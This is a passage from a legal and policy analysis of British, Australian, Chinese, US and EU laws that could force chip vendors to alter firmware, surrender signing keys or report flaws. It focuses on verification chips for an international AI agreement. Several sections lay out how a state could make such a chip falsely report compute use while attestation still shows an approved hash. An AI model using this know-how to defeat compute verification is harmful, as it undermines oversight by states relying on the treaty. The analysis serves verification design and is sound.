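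Firmware is software, so a vendor that updates it would fit this last entry even if another company had made the hardware. So would the firm that signs the firmware of a network controller inside an AI server. A British minister would have to argue that a chip vendor is a telecommunications operator, but an Australian agency could choose from several entries.

The entries require some connection with Australia, which a vendor whose products are on sale there would easily have. But the help must relate to the activities that bring the vendor under the Act, so an order about a chip that had never left a data centre in another country would have a weaker basis. The vendor could argue that its work on that chip had nothing to do with Australia. The agency might reply that it wanted a change to software that the vendor also supplies to Australian customers.

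### What counts as a systemic weakness

Under the Act's best-known safeguard, none of the three instruments can require a company to build a "systemic weakness" or "systemic vulnerability" into a form of electronic protection, or prevent it from repairing one. Electronic protection includes encryption and authentication, and secure boot would probably count as authentication.

The definition of "systemic weakness" is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, but not one that a company selectively introduces into particular devices or services connected with a particular person, even if nobody can identify that person. In Australian statutes, "person" generally includes companies and public bodies as well as individuals.

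A targeted update seems to fit this exception well. Suppose an agency orders a vendor to weaken the start-up check on chip 1001, which belongs to a company under investigation. If the vendor locks the firmware image to that chip's serial number, the change affects one device rather than a class.

The Act forbids even a selective weakness if it is likely to jeopardise the security of information held by anyone else, meaning that it creates a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access that information. The image for chip 1001 would have a fair chance of passing this test, because a thief couldn't make it run on another chip. An image not locked to one chip would be much riskier, and an order to hand over the signing key ought to fail.

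The result could change if chip 1001 were in a cloud data centre. Several customers might use it in one day, and weakening its protection could expose all of their data to outsiders. The vendor would have a good argument that the order endangered other people's information, even though it concerned a single chip. That argument would be much weaker if only one government used the chip.

The Act's ban on systemic weaknesses protects security, so it might not apply to firmware that counts only every second clock cycle. Such firmware would produce false reports but leave the encryption and the start-up check intact. The Act's limit on concealment is more helpful here. Agencies can ask companies for acts that conceal a covert operation, but that heading doesn't cover false or misleading statements or dishonest conduct. A vendor that put the altered firmware's hash on its list of approved versions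 would be telling the relying state something untrue. An agency might try to describe the work as ordinary software modification instead, but the vendor could fairly answer that its only purpose was deception.

### How Australian agencies have used the Act

According to the early public figures, police and crime agencies made seven voluntary technical assistance requests between December 2018 and June 2019 and 11 in the following year, but issued no compulsory notices in either period. These figures exclude the intelligence agencies, which are the most likely to care about a rival's chips.

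The compulsory powers may have an effect even if agencies rarely use them. A vendor that knows an agency can follow a request with a compulsory notice may prefer to agree at once, particularly as the Act protects it from some lawsuits if it does. A low number of notices is therefore weak evidence of how willing the companies were.

In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security laws, completed a review of the Act. He accepted that agencies needed powers of this kind but recommended moving approval of the compulsory notices from agency heads and the Attorney-General to an independent tribunal division led by a retired judge. He also recommended a clearer definition of systemic weakness, with examples of what the Act prohibits. Both changes would give a vendor stronger grounds for refusing an order. They would help a foreign state less, because a tribunal can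 also approve a secret order.

### The argument over these powers

Both governments say they are trying to keep abilities they already had. Police could once read a suspect's messages with a warrant, but encryption now often prevents this. The Home Office told Computer Weekly that technical capability notices are a way to maintain existing abilities against terrorism and serious crime as technology changes. After the November 2026 ruling, a government spokesperson compared online access to entering a criminal's home with a judge's permission, and said technology companies shouldn't be the ones to decide on public safety.

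That argument is reasonable for warrants but applies less well to notices. Searching one house doesn't make the neighbours less secure, whereas Apple ended up withdrawing a security feature from a whole country. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group that has brought its own claim, warns that a way into encrypted data would endanger people's bank details, health information and private conversations. Privacy International argues that hackers will exploit any weak point that a government orders, even if the order targets only some users.

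This criticism applies somewhat less to a targeted update than to the reported demand on Apple, because altering one chip's firmware doesn't make other chips easier to hack. But customers who learned that the vendor produced altered firmware might put off installing updates, including those that fix security holes.

Secrecy is harder to defend than the powers themselves. Martin notes that Jeremy Fleming, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has called for greater transparency to protect the agencies' "license to operate". In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ wrote that the details of any scheme for special access would probably come out anyway. Andrew Dwyer, who lectures in information security, argues that a notice which removes a service from millions of people shouldn't get the same protection as a live operation. An order for a handful of chips would look much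 more like a live operation, so this argument for openness would be weaker in the case where a relying state most needs openness.

Privacy International also expects orders like the one to Apple to embolden other states to make their own demands. Donald Trump said the British demand was the sort of thing "you hear about with China". A British or Australian diplomat who objected to another country's power over its chip vendors would have to explain why these laws are different. The best answer would be that British judges approve notices and that Apple could challenge its notice in court, but this defends Britain's law better than Australia's.

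## China's 2017 National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017, the day after the legislature passed it. It requires every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services but does not specify what that help involves, whereas the British and Australian laws list kinds of technical help that a government can demand. Western governments often cite the Chinese law as a reason to avoid Chinese equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether it lets an agency order changes to a product, and about how much the wording matters if no Chinese court would stop such an order.

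### The articles on assistance

The main duty, in Article 7, obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" as the law provides, in the translation from *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). The intelligence agencies are the state security organs and the intelligence branches of the police and the military. Under Article 14, they "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". The verb translated as "demand", *yaoqiu*, can also mean "require" or "request", so English versions differ in how forceful they sound.

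The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) also limits these agencies, according to a machine translation of the official text. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids the agencies from exceeding or abusing their powers.

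Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can get a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and can face prosecution if it amounts to a crime. The law sets no fine for companies. Tanner points out that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help, so an engineer who declined to sign a firmware image couldn't be sure whether refusing was an offence.

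Article 7 also obliges people to protect any intelligence secrets they know, and Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking them. An agency could therefore keep its request secret without a separate gag order. China amended the law in April 2018 after reorganising its government departments, but left these articles unchanged.

An agency that wanted source code or a signing key might prefer Article 16, which lets officials with the required papers enter restricted places and examine or obtain relevant files, materials and items. These could plausibly include a server holding a vendor's source code or the device that stores its signing key. Article 12 lets agencies form cooperative relationships with companies and entrust work to them, so an agency may not need to compel a willing vendor.

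### Whether "support" includes altering a product

Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese law enforcement, argued a few weeks after the law passed that it moved people's obligations from defence to offence. China's 2014 Counterespionage Law had required organisations to prevent and stop spying, while the new law required them to help China's own agencies collect intelligence. The 2017 law also left "intelligence work" undefined and tied it to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which extends to almost any economic, technological or cultural issue.

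Tanner didn't discuss hidden access in products, and the law doesn't mention it. But "needed support" is open-ended, and firmware that secretly copied data from a foreign server would support intelligence work in any ordinary sense. If only the vendor could sign that firmware, an agency could easily argue that it needed the vendor's support.

The drafting history gives companies little basis for claiming they are exempt. A draft from May 2017 listed enterprises among those who had to help, whereas the final Article 7 mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner saw this as a concession but doubted it would bring businesses much relief. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, concludes that the drafters deliberately chose a word that covers every type of organisation. Carlsson's reading fits the text better, since a company is plainly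 an organisation.

In May 2018, the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun wrote an opinion denying that Chinese law gives any agency the power to make Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, install backdoors. Huawei commissioned the opinion and filed it with the US telecommunications regulator. The Financial Times reported that Huawei's lawyers pointed out that the law doesn't explicitly mention installing a backdoor. Zhong Lun added that the National Intelligence Law doesn't compel "malicious activities", and that such activities would violate the privacy protections in China's constitution.

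The point about wording is correct but proves little, because American surveillance statutes don't mention firmware either, and it is uncertain whether "technical assistance" covers it. Lester Ross, a partner in the Beijing office of the American law firm WilmerHale, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. The constitutional argument is even weaker, because Article 40 of the constitution protects the privacy of citizens' correspondence, with exceptions for state security and criminal investigations, and it's hard to see how it would protect a foreign government's data centre.

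Critics also questioned how independent the opinion was. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reports that Zhong Lun's founding and managing partner was a deputy Party secretary. This makes the opinion less useful as outside confirmation, though it doesn't make the legal argument wrong. Huawei also had the London firm Clifford Chance review the opinion. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* cites an American law professor as saying that the review generally agreed with Zhong Lun. But Sinopsis found a disclaimer in the review that it should not be taken as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies.

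Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, defended the law by arguing that national intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat (2019) replied that Gu concedes the duty to spy and disputes only when the spying may begin. Article 11 partly supports Gu's argument, because it directs intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign-backed activities that endanger China's security and interests. However, Article 10 lets the agencies work abroad, and under Article 2 their work is meant to inform major national decisions, which would surely include decisions about an AI treaty.

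"Endanger" may also be a broad term. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* cites Chinese counterespionage rules from December 2017 that cover even "fabricating or distorting facts". A duty limited to defence would therefore still leave the agencies broad discretion.

Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the website China Law Translate, argues that foreigners read too much into the law. The text partly supports him. Article 7 is one of the law's general provisions, and neither it nor Article 14 contains a procedure for ordering technical work. Broad duties of this kind also weren't new, since the National Security Law of 2015 already required citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies, according to China Justice Observer.

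### What a company could do about an order

Donald Clarke, the George Washington University law professor who had read the Clifford Chance review, published a reply to Zhong Lun in March 2019. Clarke, who specializes in Chinese law, argued that the wording of the statutes matters less than whether anyone can stop the Communist Party and the government from going beyond it. If no court can stop them, Huawei would have to comply even if its lawyers were right about the law. But *Huawei* (2019), a blog post that reprints Clarke's announcement of the paper, includes an acknowledgement that another specialist, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei.

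Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law lets any individual or organisation report an agency that exceeds its powers, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result. But Tanner notes that a company may have to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves, and that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over it. Chinese companies can sue government bodies in ordinary administrative cases, but not over acts of state in areas such as defence and foreign affairs.

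Finding a lawyer to argue such a case might also be difficult. Tanner cites 2016 regulations that punish lawyers and law firms for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security. Shortly before the National Intelligence Law passed, one corporate cybersecurity specialist worried that officials could turn up at a company's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help.

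Companies in other countries have also complied with secret orders and lost court cases, but some have won. Judge Orenstein refused to make Apple unlock a phone, and an unnamed company persuaded the secret US surveillance court that a service it offered fell outside Section 702. No comparable victory over a Chinese intelligence agency is publicly known. One could have happened in secret, but that is unlikely because there is no procedure for bringing a case.

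Carlsson largely agrees with Clarke. Carlsson attributes the difficulty of refusing government requests to basic power relations and custom rather than to any statute, and says the National Intelligence Law confirmed existing practice. In 2012, five years before the law, a US congressional investigation concluded that Huawei and its competitor ZTE appeared to be legally obliged to cooperate with such requests.

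Daum may therefore be right that people read too much into the law, but this shouldn't reassure a relying state. If the agencies' power doesn't depend on the National Intelligence Law, repealing it would change little. A new Chinese statute exempting verification chips from intelligence requests would also change little, because a vendor would still need someone to enforce the exemption against the agencies.

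The Chinese government denies making such demands. Huawei has cited a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's statement that Chinese institutions don't require backdoors. Sinopsis gives this statement about as much weight as it gives Zhong Lun's opinion. Even if the statement accurately describes current policy, it wouldn't help a company that received an order contrary to that policy.

Clarke's argument shows that the authorities could probably get a signature, but not that they would try. If a backdoor were discovered, Huawei would lose foreign sales, which benefit China. Officials might therefore reserve such orders for targets that justified the risk, and these could well include chips that verify an international AI agreement.

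### Laws that mention technical support

Other Chinese laws are more specific about the help that companies must give. The table compares them with the National Intelligence Law and includes a draft cybercrime bill that China published in January 2026.

| Law | Who must help | With what | For what purpose | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Any organisation or citizen | Support, assistance and cooperation | Intelligence work | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
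| Counter-Terrorism Law, Article 18 | Telecoms and internet companies | Technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support | Preventing and investigating terrorism | Fines, or detention of responsible staff |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 (formerly 28) | Network operators | Technical support and assistance | Protecting national security and investigating crime | Fines up to RMB 500,000 |
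| Draft cybercrime law, Article 51 | Network operators | Technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support | National security, crime and terrorism | Fines up to RMB 5 million, or loss of licence |

The Counter-Terrorism Law, passed in December 2015, has the narrowest purpose. As quoted by Packet Storm, Article 18 covers only assistance in preventing and investigating terrorist activities. An agency would have to read that wording very broadly to use it to target a rival's AI chips.

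Earlier drafts of the law would have made companies install backdoors and register encryption keys with the government, according to Inside Privacy. One version also required companies to design technical interfaces into their services, according to Mondaq. Legislators dropped these requirements, which somewhat supports Zhong Lun's case because it suggests that they considered compulsory built-in access and decided against it. Orenstein drew a similar conclusion from what Congress had declined to pass, but he could act on it as a judge, whereas a Chinese company would need a court willing to do the same.

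The law firm Orrick, in *China Passes (De) Encryption Cyber Law* (2016), reads Article 18 as requiring companies to give investigators access to decryption keys. A signing key doesn't decrypt anything, so the word "decryption" doesn't obviously cover firmware, though "other technical support" might. Another law firm, Covington (2016), doubted that Article 18 would change much in practice, since Chinese authorities already had very broad access to information in security and criminal cases.

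While China's anti-terror law was still a draft, Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei defended it by comparing it to CALEA, the American wiretapping law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China says tech firms have nothing to fear from anti-terror law*. The comparison is partly fair, because both laws make phone companies help investigators. But Article 18 of the Chinese law lacks CALEA's exemption for information services and its limits on decryption.

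A chip vendor is more likely to fall under the Cybersecurity Law. Network operators "shall provide technical support and assistance" to police and national security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). This duty was in Article 28 until amendments moved it to Article 30 on 1 January 2026. The amending decision, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), raised several fines and added an article on AI but didn't change the duty.

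The law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. A network is any system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. Nearly every chip vendor meets this definition because it owns at least an office network. Article 30 contains no exception for chips the vendor has sold, though the vendor could argue that it has to help only with its own network.

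Article 30 could also cover false reports more easily than the American surveillance statutes or Britain's hacking powers, which are for obtaining information. Firmware that hid computing work from foreign inspectors would gather no intelligence, so it wouldn't fit easily under the National Intelligence Law either. Under Article 30, however, Chinese officials could describe it as protecting national security. If the treaty was binding in Chinese law, a vendor might reply that deceiving a treaty partner wasn't a lawful activity, but it would again have to find a court that agreed.

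A vendor could also cite Article 24, which forbids suppliers of network products to install malicious programs. The agency would presumably answer that software it had lawfully ordered wasn't malicious. According to *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a translation from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, an operator that refuses to help can be fined RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (roughly $7,000 to $74,000) if it ignores an order to correct its behaviour or if the case is serious. The managers responsible can be fined up to RMB 100,000.

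Installing a malicious program carries the same range of fines, but the maximum rises to RMB 10 million if the consequences are especially severe. On paper, a vendor might therefore risk a larger fine by altering its firmware than by refusing to. No large chip company would fear a fine of $74,000, so if Chinese vendors comply with unwelcome requests, the fine is probably not the reason.

The 2026 draft, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), comes from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and contains heavier penalties. Article 51 extends the Counter-Terrorism Law's wording on technical interfaces and decryption to all network operators, for national security and criminal investigations generally. The ministry would write the detailed requirements with other departments. In serious cases, a service provider that didn't help could be fined up to RMB 5 million (about $735,000) and lose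 its business licence, a threat that would matter far more to a vendor than the fine.

### Foreign companies in China and Chinese companies abroad

The National Intelligence Law covers foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries but not their parent companies abroad, according to Carlsson. Tanner notes that the articles on assistance don't limit "organizations" to Chinese ones. An American chip designer's office in Shanghai would therefore have to help if an agency asked.

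The office might not be able to help much if the signing key stayed in California. But its engineers could reveal source code or security flaws, or slip a change into firmware that colleagues in California later signed. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warns that Chinese laws may compel US firms' local Chinese employees to assist the intelligence services. A foreign vendor could reduce this risk by limiting what its Chinese staff can reach and having engineers elsewhere review their code.

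Orrick thought the Counter-Terrorism Law would cover most global technology companies with equipment, offices, employees or customers in China. The Cybersecurity Law, however, applies to building, operating, maintaining and using networks in mainland China, so a foreign vendor with no network there could argue that it owes no assistance under Article 30.

Carlsson concludes that nothing in the National Intelligence Law prevents it from covering an entire corporate group, including a Chinese vendor's foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese parent could tell its foreign subsidiary to cooperate with the intelligence services, and could make this easier by appointing as managers Chinese citizens, who are bound by the law wherever they live.

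The law's reach over foreign subsidiaries matters less for firmware than for data held overseas. If a Chinese vendor signs its firmware in China, an agency can approach the head office directly, and the altered image can reach a foreign data centre as an ordinary update. The vendor would also fall under the Cybersecurity Law because of its network in China, even if the target chip were abroad.

Installing that update could break the law of the country where the chip is. Carlsson expects conflicts of this kind. Unlike Australia's Act, China's National Intelligence Law gives companies no defence in that situation. If a relying state made tampering with verification chips a crime, it could punish the vendor's staff there afterwards, but this wouldn't give the vendor grounds under Chinese law to refuse the order.

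### No public case against a vendor

There is no public case of Chinese authorities using the National Intelligence Law to make a technology vendor alter a product, sign firmware or hand over a signing key, or of their punishing a vendor for refusing. The 2012 congressional investigation of Huawei and ZTE found a potential for security breaches rather than proof that any had occurred.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that no such order has been issued in China than in the United States, where lawsuits and leaks have exposed some secret orders. A Chinese vendor has no clear way to challenge an order in court, and an employee who leaked one could face detention. Tanner expected that officials might also keep the rules for applying the law secret.

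If each secret order had a 2% chance of becoming public, instead of the 10% in the earlier illustration, 30 orders would all stay secret about 55% of the time. The 2% figure is a guess, but it shows that a lack of public cases does little to rule out secret orders. Inspecting products helps only if the inspectors see the altered version, which limits even Britain's special centre for examining Huawei equipment. Chinese agencies may also have less need to order signatures, because rules from 2021 require vendors to report security flaws to the government.

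## China's 2021 rules on reporting vulnerabilities

A government that learns of a flaw in a chip's firmware before the vendor fixes it may be able to take over the chip without a signature. Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required vendors to report such flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry issued the rules jointly with the police ministry and the internet regulator, and Mok (2021) summarised them in English in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. The ministry receives this information routinely under the rules, whereas an agency using the National Intelligence Law has to ask a company for help.

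### The rules, article by article

Article 2 covers companies that provide network products, network operators, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes security flaws. Article 4 forbids illegally collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. Article 5, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, requires companies to keep a channel open for reports of flaws and to store the logs for at least six months. Article 6 encourages people who find a flaw to tell the vendor.

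Under Article 7, a vendor that discovers or hears of a flaw in its product must check it immediately and tell the supplier if the flaw is in a bought-in component. Within two days, the vendor must report the flaw to the industry ministry's information-sharing platform. The report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely impact, according to *China* (2024), a study by the French security company Intrinsec. The vendor must also fix the flaw promptly and help its customers protect themselves, for example by upgrading firmware. Because the two days run from discovery, the ministry will often hear of a flaw before a fix exists.

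Lawyers disagree about who has to meet the deadline. Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, apply it only to vendors and say that network operators must check and repair flaws. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies it to network operators too. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), writing that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Duan and Xie's reading fits the text best, because Article 7 addresses vendors and the rules only encourage other people to report.

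In practice the difference may be small. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that an independent researcher can still report a vulnerability to the vendor, which then has two days to report it to the ministry.

Article 9 bars researchers from revealing a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw with the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide what to publish. They also can't release attack tools or exaggerate the danger, and they need the police ministry's approval to publish flaws during major national events.

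Some of the rules resemble good practice elsewhere, since many researchers wait for a fix before publishing. A more unusual rule bars people from sending unpublished details abroad to anyone except the product's vendor. Schneier thought this merely blocked the trade in hacking tools. Security and legal experts quoted in Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) expected it to discourage research, even by Chinese citizens living overseas. A researcher in Shanghai could lawfully warn an American chip vendor about an unpublished flaw, but not an American data centre that used the chips or a foreign inspector who relied on the chips' reports.

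According to CSET's translation, a vendor that fails to fix or report a flaw risks the same fines under the Cybersecurity Law as one that installs a malicious program, up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million).

### Foreign chips sold in China

The rules expressly cover hardware. The Cybersecurity Law doesn't define "network product", but its definition of a network is broad, so an AI chip in a connected server very likely qualifies. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also describes the reporting duty as covering hardware flaws.

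It is less certain which foreign vendors the rules cover. Article 2 refers to providers within China, which might leave out a company that sells through a distributor and has no Chinese office. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty as applying to any company doing business in China. They found a handful of foreign firms on a 2022 list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial control products, so at least some foreign vendors comply. The rules probably cover a chip designer with staff and customers in China. A vendor shut out of the Chinese market by export controls would have a better argument for not reporting flaws.

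Even then, a Chinese server maker that found a flaw in the foreign vendor's chip would have to notify the vendor as its supplier. It would probably also have to report the flaw to the ministry, because its own servers would be affected.

A vendor usually ships much the same firmware everywhere, so if it reports a flaw in chips it sells in Shenzhen, the ministry also learns about a weakness in the same chips in Texas. A separate firmware version for China would prevent this only if the flaw was in code the versions didn't share.

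### Where the reports go

Cary and Del Rosso used published rules, membership lists and procurement documents to trace where these reports go. Vendors report to the industry ministry's platform, which the rules require to share what it receives with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response team. Duan and Xie also name this platform, as does Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*, but Intrinsec instead names a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

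CNCERT/CC runs its own database and distributes reports to partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem; and a university centre that studies how to carry out and resist advanced hacking.

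The documents therefore show that an intelligence office belongs to a group with access to these reports, but not that any particular flaw went from a vendor's report to a hacking operation. Cary and Del Rosso infer that reported flaws are used for hacking, arguing that organisations with ties to hacking would be negligent if they didn't use their access. The inference is reasonable, but The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* presented it as fact. The platform is hard to study from outside because it admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

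The Ministry of State Security's past handling of its own vulnerability database makes the inference more plausible. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database had published some serious flaws unusually late, and its statistical analysis suggested that the ministry had passed them to hackers first. Cary and Del Rosso found that the database's monthly reports stop in November 2017, the month Recorded Future published its analysis.

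By 2023, 151 companies were reporting flaws to this database. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from its membership requirements that these companies must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. These figures are quotas, not counts of actual submissions. Companies join voluntarily, so their submissions would continue even if China repealed the 2021 rules.

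A leak from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, shows employees discussing a request to the police ministry for previously unknown flaws that researchers had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This is better evidence that contractors expect the police to have useful flaws, but these flaws came from a contest, not from vendors' compulsory reports.

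Chinese law formally forbids such use. Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, departments may use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, and Article 74 provides for disciplinary action if they use it for anything else. But the discipline is internal, and a foreign vendor would have little chance of discovering a violation. An agency might also argue that hacking a rival protected China's networks.

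The reports could help with defence. Cary and Del Rosso think that security companies with access to them could learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, which would be an advantage over the American system. They found less evidence that the vendors benefit. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. At least one foreign company that was submitting flaws in its own products said it received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. This may mean that officials were holding flaws back for hackers to use, but rivalry between agencies or a wait for fixes could also explain some of the decline in publication.

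### Log4j, a rise in attacks and SharePoint

People often cite three episodes as evidence of how the rules work in practice. The first concerns Log4j, free software that many programs use to keep logs. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in it and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. The Chinese industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. In December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months.

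Alibaba wasn't Log4j's vendor, so on Duan and Xie's reading it didn't have to report the flaw within two days. The suspension suggests that the ministry expects more from large companies than the rules require. But Alibaba may also have accepted extra duties as a partner, and the government was already disciplining it in other ways, including a record antitrust fine that April. The ministry also had an obvious defensive reason to be angry, since the flaw exposed a huge number of Chinese systems. The episode is good evidence of pressure to report, but it provides no evidence about hacking.

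Microsoft reported in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, which are flaws the vendor hasn't fixed yet. It considered the reporting rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso cite this to support their conclusions but acknowledge that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Security companies had also recorded an unusually large number of zero-day attacks worldwide in 2021, most of which the Chinese rules can't explain. Better detection and the flaws that Chinese contractors find for themselves might account for much of the increase.

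The third episode began in July 2025, when hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. It had already described the flaws to members of its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies early warning so they can protect their customers. Some members were Chinese. The attacks began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft released its first fix, and the company investigated whether a member had leaked the details.

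That August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving some Chinese members demonstration code for new flaws and would instead give them a written description when the fix came out. The restriction applied to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, so Microsoft evidently saw the rules as a risk. But it has not publicly confirmed a leak. A researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and others could have found them independently. Microsoft was also under political pressure that summer over its use of engineers in China, which would have made a restriction attractive whatever the investigation found.

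Much Chinese hacking doesn't depend on early knowledge of flaws. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (October 2026), written with agencies from several other countries, listed eight flaws that one set of hackers had used, with catalogue numbers dating from 2014 to 2023. The same month, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, described a suspected Chinese campaign that took over firewalls using flaws in PHP and Linux. The PHP flaws were already public, but many owners hadn't installed the fix.

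### A flaw in place of a signature

Suppose an American vendor sells the same verification chip in China and the United States. On 1 March it discovers a flaw in version 7 of its firmware that lets anyone who sends the chip an overlong management message run their own code on it. The vendor reports the flaw to the Chinese ministry on 3 March and fixes it in version 8, released on 30 April. For the 58 days in between, Chinese officials know a way into every chip that runs version 7.

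If chip 1001 is in a Chinese data centre, the operator can itself send the message and make the running firmware count only every second clock cycle, while leaving chip 1002 alone. The image stored on chip 1001 is still the vendor's genuine version 7, with a valid signature. If attestation reports only the hash that the chip measured at start-up, American inspectors will see the approved value.

The Chinese government would struggle to make an American vendor sign altered firmware. An order to sign is mainly useful to the state whose law binds the vendor, but a duty to report flaws also helps a state where the vendor only sells its products. With a reporting duty, the vendor doesn't learn which chips the state has chosen, and the state doesn't need a gag order.

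To attack a chip in an American data centre, Chinese hackers would first need to reach its management connection, perhaps through another machine on the same network. They could then use the flaw to copy data or make the chip send false reports.

The amount of advance notice the ministry gets varies a great deal. Cary and Del Rosso cite a figure of nine days from the report of a software flaw to its fix in 2018 and 2019, which would give the ministry about a week. Hardware flaws can take much longer. Google researchers told Intel about the processor flaw Spectre in June 2017, and the public learned of it in January 2018. If the Chinese rules had existed then and applied to Intel, the ministry could have had roughly seven months' notice. Even without the rules, Intel told some Chinese customers before it told the US government, according to the Wall Street Journal.

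The fix doesn't protect a chip until the owner installs it. A week after the PHP flaws became public, American operators had fixed more than a quarter of their exposed services and Chinese operators only 4%, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys in InternetUA's summary of a ChinaTalk essay (2026). An operator that wanted to cheat would have a reason to delay installing the fix.

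A flaw is still less useful than a signature. An agency can order a signature when it needs one, but it has to wait for a suitable flaw, and many flaws only let an attacker crash a chip or read a little of its memory. Code that an attacker runs through a flaw also usually disappears when the chip restarts, because secure boot would reject an altered image in storage. The attacker must then break in again, whereas firmware signed by the vendor would survive every restart.

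A flaw in the start-up code itself can be an exception. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the permanent start-up code of several generations of iPhone, including the model the FBI had wanted Apple to unlock. Apple couldn't fix the flaw in phones it had already sold, because no update can change that code. An attacker still needed physical access to the phone and had to repeat the attack after each restart. A similar flaw in a verification chip would be especially useful to the data centre's operator, who always has physical access to the chip.

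The vendor also has more freedom than it would under a secret order to sign altered firmware. It can still warn its customers, look for signs of an attack and speed up the fix.

Other people may find the same flaw. In the ChinaTalk essay, the journalist Chang Che argues that AI has made flaws so easy to discover that fixing them quickly is now the harder task. If that is right, an exclusive early report would be worth less to an intelligence agency. But there would also be more reports, and an agency interested in one model of chip needs only one usable flaw.

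### How the United States and the European Union differ

The US government has no general power to make vendors report flaws they have found in their products. Its agencies find and buy flaws themselves, and must then decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the vendor. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017. An agency that has a new flaw submits it to a board of intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying and police work against the danger to Americans who use the product. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reconsiders each year.

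The process doesn't cover flaws that an agency has agreed with a supplier or foreign partner to keep confidential. In 2016 the FBI didn't submit the method it had used on Farook's iPhone, saying it hadn't bought the technical details and so had nothing to review. The US government publishes the number of flaws it discloses (39 for 2023) but not the number it keeps secret.

The United States also keeps some flaws for hacking. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council report that urges the country to strengthen its supply of them to stay competitive. A Chinese data centre that uses American chips therefore has reason to worry that US agencies know of flaws in them. But US agencies, unlike Chinese ones, have to discover or buy a flaw, or persuade the vendor to share it.

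Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw they know attackers are exploiting in connected hardware or software they sell in the EU. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A detailed final report is due 14 days after a fix is available.

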